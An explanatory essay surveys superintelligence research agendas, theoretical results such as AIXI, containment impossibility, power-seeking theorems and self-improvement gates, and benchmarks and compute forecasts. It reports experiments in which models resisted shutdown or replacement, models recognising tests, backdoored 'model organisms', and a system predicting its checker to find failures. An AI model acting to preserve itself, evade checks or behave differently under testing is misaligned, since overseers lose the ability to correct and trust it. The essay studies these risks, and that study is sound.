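Participants from 13 countries held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) then added societal resilience as a fourth area of research, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Casper and Mindermann also noted that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so researchers now need ways to check the supervising systems. They reported that scientists had credible fears that autonomous agents could soon spread online like an invasive species.

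Most of the new priorities concern harms that are already happening or seem close, such as cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and help with biological weapons. The heading "AGI and ASI control problem" became "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". The new edition is therefore more about present systems than the old one. It also includes planning for failed safeguards, which brings it a little closer to Yamakawa, although these are failures that people could recover from.

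### "From AGI to ASI": asking how it would happen

Genewein and colleagues begin by describing four technological pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up AGI, shifts to new AI paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They do not know how far any of these pathways will lead, so they end with a list of 42 open questions in seven groups.

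The largest group is about obstacles. Developers may run out of useful training data, and AI research may get harder faster than AI can make it easier. Physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, which may limit how fast intelligence can grow. A model trained on human writing may also never get beyond human concepts.

Recursive improvement gets its own group because nobody understands it well and it could change every forecast. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to separate its mechanisms and measure each one. For example, a fixed model often finds better answers when it has more time to search, and developers can then train the next model on those answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess and Go this way, but those games have a clear winner. It is unclear how long the process can continue in fields where answers can't be checked as reliably, and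 when it starts to make the model worse. Genewein and colleagues also ask what would still slow science down if intellectual work became almost free.

Two groups of questions, on forecasting and benchmarking, concern where AI stands and where it is heading. The forecasting questions cover which quantities to track, such as the cost of computation, how they affect one another, and which thresholds would show that one scenario is coming true rather than another. The benchmarking questions cover how to test AI systems once comparison with people no longer shows how the systems differ. Genewein and colleagues think both forecasting and benchmarking should become permanent, large-scale efforts.

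Published research agendas also cover how the abilities of a group of AI systems grow as it gains members, and whether a given amount of computing power is better used for more copies of a model or for a larger model. Both these groups and mixed groups of people and superintelligent systems would need protection against falsehoods that spread from one member to the next.

The theoretical questions concern AIXI, an idealised agent that would achieve the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers need to know how closely a real system could approximate it, and on which kinds of problem. They also need to know whether uneven abilities are a basic property of intelligence or whether AI only looks uneven because people use themselves as the standard. If unevenness is basic, even an ASI might have surprising weaknesses.

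Only five of the 42 questions fall under safety, alignment and society. Genewein and colleagues assume that people will solve alignment well enough, which lets them concentrate on technology, but they stress that this is "by no means a given". They still ask whether superhuman systems would be easier or harder to align, and whether taxes or prohibitions would be the better way to slow AI down. They also acknowledge that developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research, so a failure of alignment could slow the progress they are trying to predict.

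### What the agendas share and what they leave out

The table compares the original versions of the two agendas that their authors later revised, together with the DeepMind list of questions.

| Research area | Yamakawa | *Singapore Consensus* | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | How values might emerge in societies of AI agents | Agent foundations; proofs that a system meets its specification | How closely real systems can approach the theoretical limit of intelligence |
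| Measurement | No theme of its own | Tests for dangerous abilities; audits; a science of measurement | Tests that work above human level; forecasting models |
| Understanding | Motives and decisions of a superintelligence; an AI interpreter | Interpretability; how training data shapes behaviour | Whether people can predict what an ASI will be able to do |
| Supervision | Only until a new superintelligence is stable | Scalable oversight, monitoring, off-switches, containment | How to steer groups of AGIs |
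| Values | Whether AI could come to care about all intelligent life | How to specify what people want, including when they disagree | What makes AI systems easier to align |
| Cooperation | Negotiation and partnership with a superintelligence | Cooperation among AI agents; shared safety work among rivals | When groups outperform individuals; how mixed groups resist falsehoods |
| Institutions | Decentralised social and economic systems | Incident response; norms for AI systems that act independently | Ways to slow AI down; how science could handle a flood of results |
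| Human adaptation | Purpose, education, culture, settling space | Very little | How a shift from labour to capital affects people's power |

All three agendas deal with groups of AI systems as well as single machines, and all three take self-preservation seriously, but they treat it differently. Yamakawa assumes that a lasting superintelligence will want to preserve itself. The Singapore participants cite experiments in which current models, in certain scenarios, acted to avoid being replaced. Genewein and colleagues list self-preservation as a risk to analyse as models become more capable. The experiments support the general idea, but they do not establish Yamakawa's premise, which applies to any superintelligence that lasts.

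Some subjects appear in only one agenda. Only Yamakawa asks what people would be worth to a superintelligence, or how they might bargain with it. The *Singapore Consensus* is the only one to set out a programme of interpretability, containment and off-switches, and only Genewein and colleagues ask how to measure general ability once it has passed the human level. The other two agendas will eventually need such a measure. Without one, Yamakawa cannot estimate when people become unnecessary, and a regulator cannot set a limit on abilities that no test can detect.

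These differences come largely from the agendas' starting assumptions. Yamakawa expects supervision to fail, so he says little about it and asks instead how people would live afterwards. The Singapore participants assume that someone can still inspect a model, retrain it or switch it off, and most of their topics are tools for doing so. They define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, but say almost nothing about what people should do in that situation. Genewein and colleagues assume that alignment works, so safety is a small part of their study of technological progress.

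None of the agendas covers when people should switch from trying to control a superintelligence to trying to live with it. The two strategies can conflict. An off-switch is a basic safeguard if people can keep control, but if they cannot, a self-preserving superintelligence may see it as a threat. Anyone preparing for both outcomes would therefore have to combine Yamakawa's list with the Singapore one and also work out which safeguards are worth keeping after they stop being reliable, and which would only provoke the system.

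The agendas also do not address who should decide whether to build a superintelligence. Yamakawa doubts that anyone can stop it, the Singapore participants excluded policy, and Genewein and colleagues ask how a slowdown could work but not who would have the right to order one.

### Research programmes and mere titles

Some of these themes have experiments or proofs that other researchers can build on, while others are still only questions. Most of the programmes are on the Singapore list. Researchers have run experiments on scalable oversight, interpretability and attacks on safeguards. They have also built "model organisms", which are AI models given a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can find it. The name comes from medicine, where scientists give mice a disease to test a treatment.

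Loss-of-control assessment is at an earlier stage. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves or resist shutdown, but they call the subject "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Some software has formal guarantees, but nobody can yet give strong ones for the behaviour of the most advanced models. Human-centric oversight is barely developed, since researchers still have to work out how to measure what a person can control.

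The areas on the DeepMind list are just as unevenly developed. The theory of AIXI is about twenty years old, and economists and forecasters have built models that connect computing power, AI research and economic growth. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues say that no benchmark yet measures general superhuman ability. Researchers can start studying scaling laws for groups of agents now, because they can run large groups of existing models. Research on mixed groups of people and superintelligent systems will have to wait longer, unless experiments with weaker systems turn out to be a good substitute.

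Yamakawa's agenda has the fewest results, but it has become somewhat more organised. The call for papers *PSS 2025* announced its first workshop at a major AI conference, in Philadelphia in March 2025. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) hypothesised that advanced AI might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. The agenda's most developed theme is emergent machine ethics, the study of ethical norms that AI systems might form for themselves. Yamakawa and Endo (2025) presented this theme as a foundation for the whole approach in *Emergent Machine Ethics*. A workshop in Singapore in January 2026 also had the theme in its title, and Inoue (2026) discussed using language models in democratic decisions there.

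In the same month, the AI Alignment Network (2026) announced a group chaired by Yamakawa to continue the work, and invited researchers and donors to join before the group had settled on a mission. His proposals on extraterrestrial threats, space settlement and deterring a superintelligence still exist only as titles. Some may have to stay that way, because nobody can practise negotiating with a superintelligence. But researchers don't need one to study how people find purpose without paid work, or how a decentralised society copes when a system it depends on fails.

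## What can be proved about superintelligence before it exists?

Mathematicians can prove things about machines that nobody has built, as long as they define the machine exactly. In 1936, years before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing proved that there are questions no computer can answer. A theorem about superintelligence would likewise hold for every machine that fits its assumptions. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, and most of the disagreement is about whether a real system would fit the assumptions.

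### A score for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wanted to measure the intelligence of people, dogs, robots and prediction programs on one scale. An IQ test was unsuitable because it compares a person with other people. They surveyed the definitions that psychologists had proposed and defined intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

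To make this exact, they describe an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to an action with a new observation and a new reward, such as a game of chess or a fruit machine. They consider every environment that a computer could simulate and cap the total reward in each at 1. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes an environment, and its weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves it. The score of an agent π is then

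Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over all the environments.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers and only three environments:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
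| Score | | | about 0.253 | about 0.278 |

The generalist scores higher overall despite doing worse in the environment with the most weight. Its best result, the 0.9 in environment C, adds less than 0.03 to its score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low on the full scale, because it can only play chess and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

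They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because preferring simple explanations may be a good habit for an agent, but it does not follow that simple worlds should dominate a measure of what the agent can do in ours.

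The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. If another language could describe environment A in one bit instead of two, the specialist would score about 0.478 and the generalist 0.428, which would reverse their order. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they had not proved this and conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution.

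Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter defend having a definition anyway, noting that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although no set of tests could rule out every pattern. Because the score can't be calculated exactly, nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score no better than some learning algorithms.

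### AIXI, the best possible agent on average

Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new when the information is likely to increase its later reward and stops when it has learned enough.

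AIXI's optimality is less impressive than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from the equations for AIXI. No agent can beat it on average over all environments under its own starting probabilities, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note each time he says yes, so an intelligent player learns to keep saying it. When he says yes to the thirteenth note, the man shoots him, whereas a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived.

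Hutter also proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that every agent, even one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal in the same class of environments, because for any agent one can devise an environment that rewards exactly what it does. The paper also gives examples of bad starting probabilities. An agent that begins almost certain that the world punishes exploration may never explore, and so never find out that it was wrong.

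For real systems, AIXI is mainly an upper limit. It shows how much an agent could learn from a given amount of data, but not how close a particular machine could get or what resources that would take. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with a network together with its training procedure. A finished model should be compared with AIXI after it has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised network could beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not show how to build a modern one. AIXI also receives its goal from outside, as a stream of rewards, so it is little help in working out what goals a trained network has picked up.

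### Could a program check whether another program will do harm?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to prove a limit on control. Two of the group, Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, had also worked on the machine behaviour proposal. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world. It assumes that the machine can run any other program and can do at least one thing that harms people. To contain the machine, a checker would have to examine the program and its input, stop the program if it would do harm and let it run otherwise. The checker must always finish and give the right answer.

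Their argument uses Turing's halting problem. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run for ever. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, which of these will happen. Now suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker. Take any program T whose fate is unknown and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on its input, sealed off from the world so that it can't hurt anyone.
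2. When T has finished, do something harmful.

The new program reaches its second step, and so does harm, only if T halts. The harm checker's answer would therefore also show whether T halts. Since this would work for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies to all programs and has little to do with intelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the core of the proof goes back to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. The proof rules out a checker that works on every program, but particular programs can still be checked. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check, and engineers have formally verified much larger ones, including an operating system.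 CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, and answer that verification works only for very restricted programs and that a machine so restricted couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that these are not arbitrary problems, so designers could build a very capable machine that does not run arbitrary programs. I find CSER's logic more convincing, but nobody has yet built such a machine or shown how much ability it would lose.

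The proof also leaves out the simple option of a checker that may answer "don't know". If it blocks everything it cannot show to be safe, it never lets a harmful program through, though it also stops many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers could exist, with an error rate that can be made as small as desired but never zero. They also assume that the checker has a precise definition of harm, though writing one for a real system might be harder than anything in the proof.

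The paper's example of a hard problem shows that particular cases can be solved even when no general procedure exists. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and the case of programs with five internal states was still open in 2021. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it in 2024. Modern AI models are enormously bigger than these programs, and even the six-state case remains far out of reach, which fits the general result that the work needed grows without limit as programs get bigger.

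### Why agents with different goals might seek the same things

Some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even though nobody knows what its goal would be. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He assumed that an advanced system would choose its actions by how well they serve its goal. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win games after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would help it play better, and to resist changes to its goal, because it would win fewer games if it pursued something else. Omohundro expected such tendencies in systems of almost any design unless their builders took care to counteract them.

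The weak point in the argument for instrumental convergence is the step from having a reason to acting on it. For example, a robot that has to win one game by Friday gains little from taking over a data centre, and might lose the game while trying.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a set of states that an agent can move between. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could collect from there by following an optimal policy, averaged over many reward functions. An agent in a high-power state is therefore well placed to pursue a wide range of goals.

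A small invented example shows how the theorem works. A patient agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on and choose among three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on, although none of the rewards has anything to do with survival. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, which says roughly that an action is optimal for most reward functions if it keeps open a matching copy of every option another action offers, plus additional options.

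The result has exceptions, because gaining power can delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than one that leads to a state with a power of 2/3. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to policies that fall slightly short of optimal.

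A bigger problem is that the theorem's "most reward functions" is a count of possible functions, and developers do not pick one at random. They train a model on particular tasks and can penalise it for resisting shutdown. The trained network may not maximise any reward function. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the example had three different ways of being off, being off would be best for half the reward functions, and there would be no majority. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem to forecast what training will produce. The theorem is a good reason to worry about a powerful optimiser whose goal nobody has chosen with care, but it cannot be used to calculate the probability that a given model will seek power.

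### Can an agent trust its successor?

In Good's intelligence explosion, a careful machine would try to check that its successor will act well, but it can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI studied a strict version of this problem, in which an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets its goal.

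Such an agent can check a proof about a single action. Delegating to a successor is harder, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, because the agent has to approve every judgement the successor might make. It must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, makes this difficult. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) summarizes it, if a sufficiently strong system of logic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

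If the system could prove that any proof of "1 equals 2" would be reliable, it could prove that 1 equals 2. So a consistent system cannot prove that its own proofs are always reliable. An agent that can't vouch for its own reasoning also can't vouch for a successor that reasons in the same way. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system of logic, but that successor could approve only a weaker one still, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Researchers call this problem for self-improving agents the Löbian obstacle.

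Researchers have found partial ways around this problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a fixed level of logical strength. In their work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability, so that a reasoner can come to trust its later beliefs without proving them correct. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

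The main criticism is that real AI doesn't work by proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical estimate because it still depends on assumed probabilities. The criticism has held up, since companies now use models to help build the next ones without waiting for a proof. The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't prevent self-improvement, though it does show that one kind of guarantee is harder to get than people might have hoped.

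In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) restated the problem in terms closer to current practice. In their model, an AI system proposes updates to itself, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or another model, accepts or rejects each one. They proved that no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate. The update runs the gate on itself, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

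Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Hiding the gate makes the troublesome update harder to find, but the update still exists. Either half of the guarantee is easy to meet alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is also safe, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

Developers can escape the theorem by limiting the time for each test and the number of proposals the system can make, so that the gate can try them all. The self-defeating update no longer works, because it would run out of time while running the gate inside itself. But the guarantee now covers only the score on the timed tests, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the system loses abilities. A system might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so that its timed score is 0. Each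 update passes the gate without cheating, because it makes the system fast at one task, but it also makes the system useless at another. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from ten to five.

This may be the most useful result of the group for people who run such systems, because it does not depend on a strange self-referential program and it suggests a remedy: occasionally repeating the tests with a much longer time limit. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, but that does not show that a person would judge better. Separate proofs address whether people can judge such work with help from other AI systems, for example through debate.

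### Why a hard problem may not be much of an obstacle

Impossibility results can mislead us about what is possible in practice, and chess is the standard example. Perfect play is out of reach because Shannon's procedure would have to examine far more games than any computer could. Mathematicians have also proved that the work required for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Yet a free program on an ordinary phone, though imperfect, plays much better than people do and can beat the world champion.

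Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess. Chess programs improved because designers found better ways to search, such as estimating how good a position is without playing it out. Many hardness results describe the worst case, and a good approximate answer to a typical case may take little computation. A superintelligent machine could not send signals faster than light or solve the halting problem, but Genewein and colleagues say we also cannot tell from such limits whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

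Some hardness results also depend on conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles always grows exponentially with their size, and theorists have derived the difficulty of many other problems from it. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. If one holds up, some problems may be easier than theorists assumed.

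So hardness offers people little protection from a superintelligence, which would only need to outplay them. It is also a poor reason to give up on checking AI systems, because an imperfect checker can still catch a great deal. But the worst case matters much more for a checker than for a chess program, because a system that has learned to predict its checker might deliberately search for the rare case in which the checker fails.

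### Bringing the theory closer to trained models

AIXI is a flawed model of a real machine because it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another agent like it. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is incomputable. A real superintelligence would be part of the world and would probably share it with similar systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to this situation. Its agents can consider hypotheses about programs that use the same kind of predictor as they do, so they can predict one another. The paper proves that such a predictor exists, but it is an ideal that nobody can run. Wyeth and Hutter developed a related agent, joint AIXI, at about the same time.

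Another line of work connects AIXI to the way companies train language models. A program that predicts a text well can also compress it, because it needs to store only the places where its predictions went wrong. AIXI's predictor is the ideal version of such a program. Genewein and colleagues describe training a large network on a huge range of text as a limited approximation to this predictor, one that could in principle get closer as the network and its data grow. They also cite recent proofs that the predictor could perform most of AIXI's functions, with planning added. Companies already build agents in a broadly similar way, by combining a trained predictor with some means of searching and planning.

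This is some reason to think that current methods could go a long way, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments assume a big enough network and a training method that finds the right settings, and today's models still have trouble learning continually and planning reliably. The theory also concerns how well a network can predict, and two networks that predict equally well could behave very differently once developers have trained them to act. No theorem yet connects that training to the resulting goals.

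## How could abilities beyond the human level be measured and predicted?

The Legg-Hutter score extends far beyond human ability, but nobody can calculate it. Researchers instead measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually written by people, with answers that people can check. A benchmark separates good models from bad ones as long as they get some tasks right and others wrong. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and even a much better model can't score much higher.

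### Why tests written by people run out

FrontierMath is an example of how quickly a benchmark can become saturated. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released the hardest part of the benchmark, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared this part saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

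The corrections also show that benchmarks can contain many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software faults. The automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. When models score near the top of a benchmark, errors in the test can affect the results more than differences between the models do. These errors will also be harder to find when the model knows more than the people who wrote the test.

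METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to build a scale that could measure more capable models. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because nobody can say how much harder one benchmark is than another. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which means it had an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert that long, regardless of how long o3 itself needs. Horizons had doubled about every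 seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

This scale is also starting to reach its limit. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In May METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

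Even below that limit the figures are rough. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. It also reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. In March METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons (the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time) by up to 100%.

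METR could add longer tasks, but to time a month-long task it would have to pay an expert for a month. A task at the level of superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. They concede that a benchmark of such tasks would be completely impractical. They also doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence from its work on mundane tasks alone, since many weaker systems would do those equally well.

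### Tests without a human ceiling

One way to measure abilities beyond the human level is to have a program write the tests. SuperARC, a benchmark that Genewein and colleagues describe, generates puzzles at chosen levels of algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. The system under test has to work out the rule behind a pattern and predict how it continues. The generator can always use a longer rule, so human ability doesn't limit how hard the puzzles can get. However, the length of that rule is only an upper limit on the pattern's complexity, because a shorter rule may produce the same pattern. Complexity is also a poor guide to difficulty at the extreme, because a random string has the highest complexity but contains no rule to find. The larger doubt is whether a system that excels at such puzzles would also be good at other tasks,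 such as running a laboratory.

Developers measure superhuman chess programs by having them play each other. Such contests work at any level of ability, but they only rank the contestants. Winning three games out of four does not show what either system could do outside the game, and all the contestants may share a weakness that none of them exploits. Nobody knows which contests would together test general ability, or what a test of superhuman cooperation would look like. Genewein and colleagues also suggest having one AI design the smallest set of tests that best separates the others. Somebody would still have to confirm the answers, and the tests that separate systems most sharply might measure trivial quirks.

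Open problems in science need no answer key, and a solution is useful in itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI could arrive at general relativity with only the information Einstein had. Today's models have all been trained on text about Einstein, so developers would have to train a new one on older texts. Genewein and colleagues object to open problems mainly because success is rare, which makes the feedback slow and noisy. Each problem can also be used only once, and it can take years to find out whether a new theory is right. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about starlight in 1919.

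The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes better use of existing benchmarks by combining them statistically. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a medium one, while a new model scores 85% on the medium test and 15% on a hard one. Because both took the medium test, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of all three tests and the ability of both systems on a single scale. Genewein and colleagues call this a sound framework for extrapolation. But the index still can't separate two models that both get everything right, and its units have no obvious meaning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Nobody can tell from the 16-point difference what Opus 4.8 can do that 3.7 Sonnet can't.

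All these methods also depend on a system doing its best, but some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. For now, the index is probably the best way to compare models over several years. Contests are the only replacement with a long record of measuring ability above the human level, though only in a few games.

### Four pathways and what might block them

The simplest way from AGI to superintelligence would be to continue with larger models, more data and more computing power. Researchers have found "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's performance improves as these inputs grow. Many have held for models much larger than those used to derive them, though some have failed. Genewein and colleagues think two problems could slow this path. High-quality human text may run out later this decade (the "data wall"), though training on simulations, or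 on answers that a model finds through search, might make up for the shortage. Scaling also needs more money, chips and energy, and its cost may grow faster than the income from AI. Adding chips also helps less when they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

New methods might make up for a slowdown in scaling. Developers now freeze a network after training, so it does not keep learning from experience. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that such frozen networks are not enough for AGI. Researchers are working on the known gaps, but a completely new approach is nearly impossible to predict.

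A deeper problem would be the "abstraction barrier" hypothesized by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors. He suggests that systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but whose text covers only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If a machine needs physical experiments to form new concepts, its progress would depend partly on how fast chemicals react and organisms grow. Nobody has run the test, and new proofs found by models don't settle the question, because a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

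Large groups of AGIs might get round such limits even if no single system became much more intelligent. A human company needs layers of managers because its chief executive can't talk to everyone, whereas an AI chief executive in some sense could. Its workforce could also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that cheaper models and additional hardware could support 25 times as many AI systems each year. However, human organisations also benefit from specialists, and the specialists in today's AI groups are often the same model with different instructions. These groups benefit mostly from working in parallel, which helps little when each step depends on the one before.

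The remaining pathway is recursive improvement, which can involve more than program code. AI systems can design better models and chips, produce proofs or software tools that later systems learn from, and divide up work so that they can use the resources they save for further growth. The usual obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues argue that if AI can do the research, a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute would supply 18 times as many researchers in little more than a year. Even with more researchers, larger experiments would still need time and hardware.

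Recursive self-improvement also requires a score that shows which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a good score above the human level the "Evaluation Problem". Without a good score, the process could stall or produce systems that are good only at exploiting flaws in the test.

The last friction is a deliberate slowdown, after an accident or because the public turns against AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Rivalry between countries makes a slowdown less likely. Genewein and colleagues do not estimate how strong any of the seven frictions will be, so their list is more useful as a guide to what researchers should track than as a forecast.

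### Ten times more each year

The growth of effective compute is easier to extrapolate than the growth of ability. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about 3 times as much. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

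They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainty compounds. The table illustrates how much it compounds, using errors of 20%.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The three factors, unrounded | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Rounded down | 10 | 10 billion |
| Each factor 20% lower | 5.76 | 40 million |
| Each factor 20% higher | 19.44 | 7.7 trillion |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |

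An error of 20% in each factor is modest for this field, yet it makes the high result almost 200,000 times the low one. Some errors would probably cancel out, but larger errors are also possible. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, which alone would multiply the ten-year result by 1,024.

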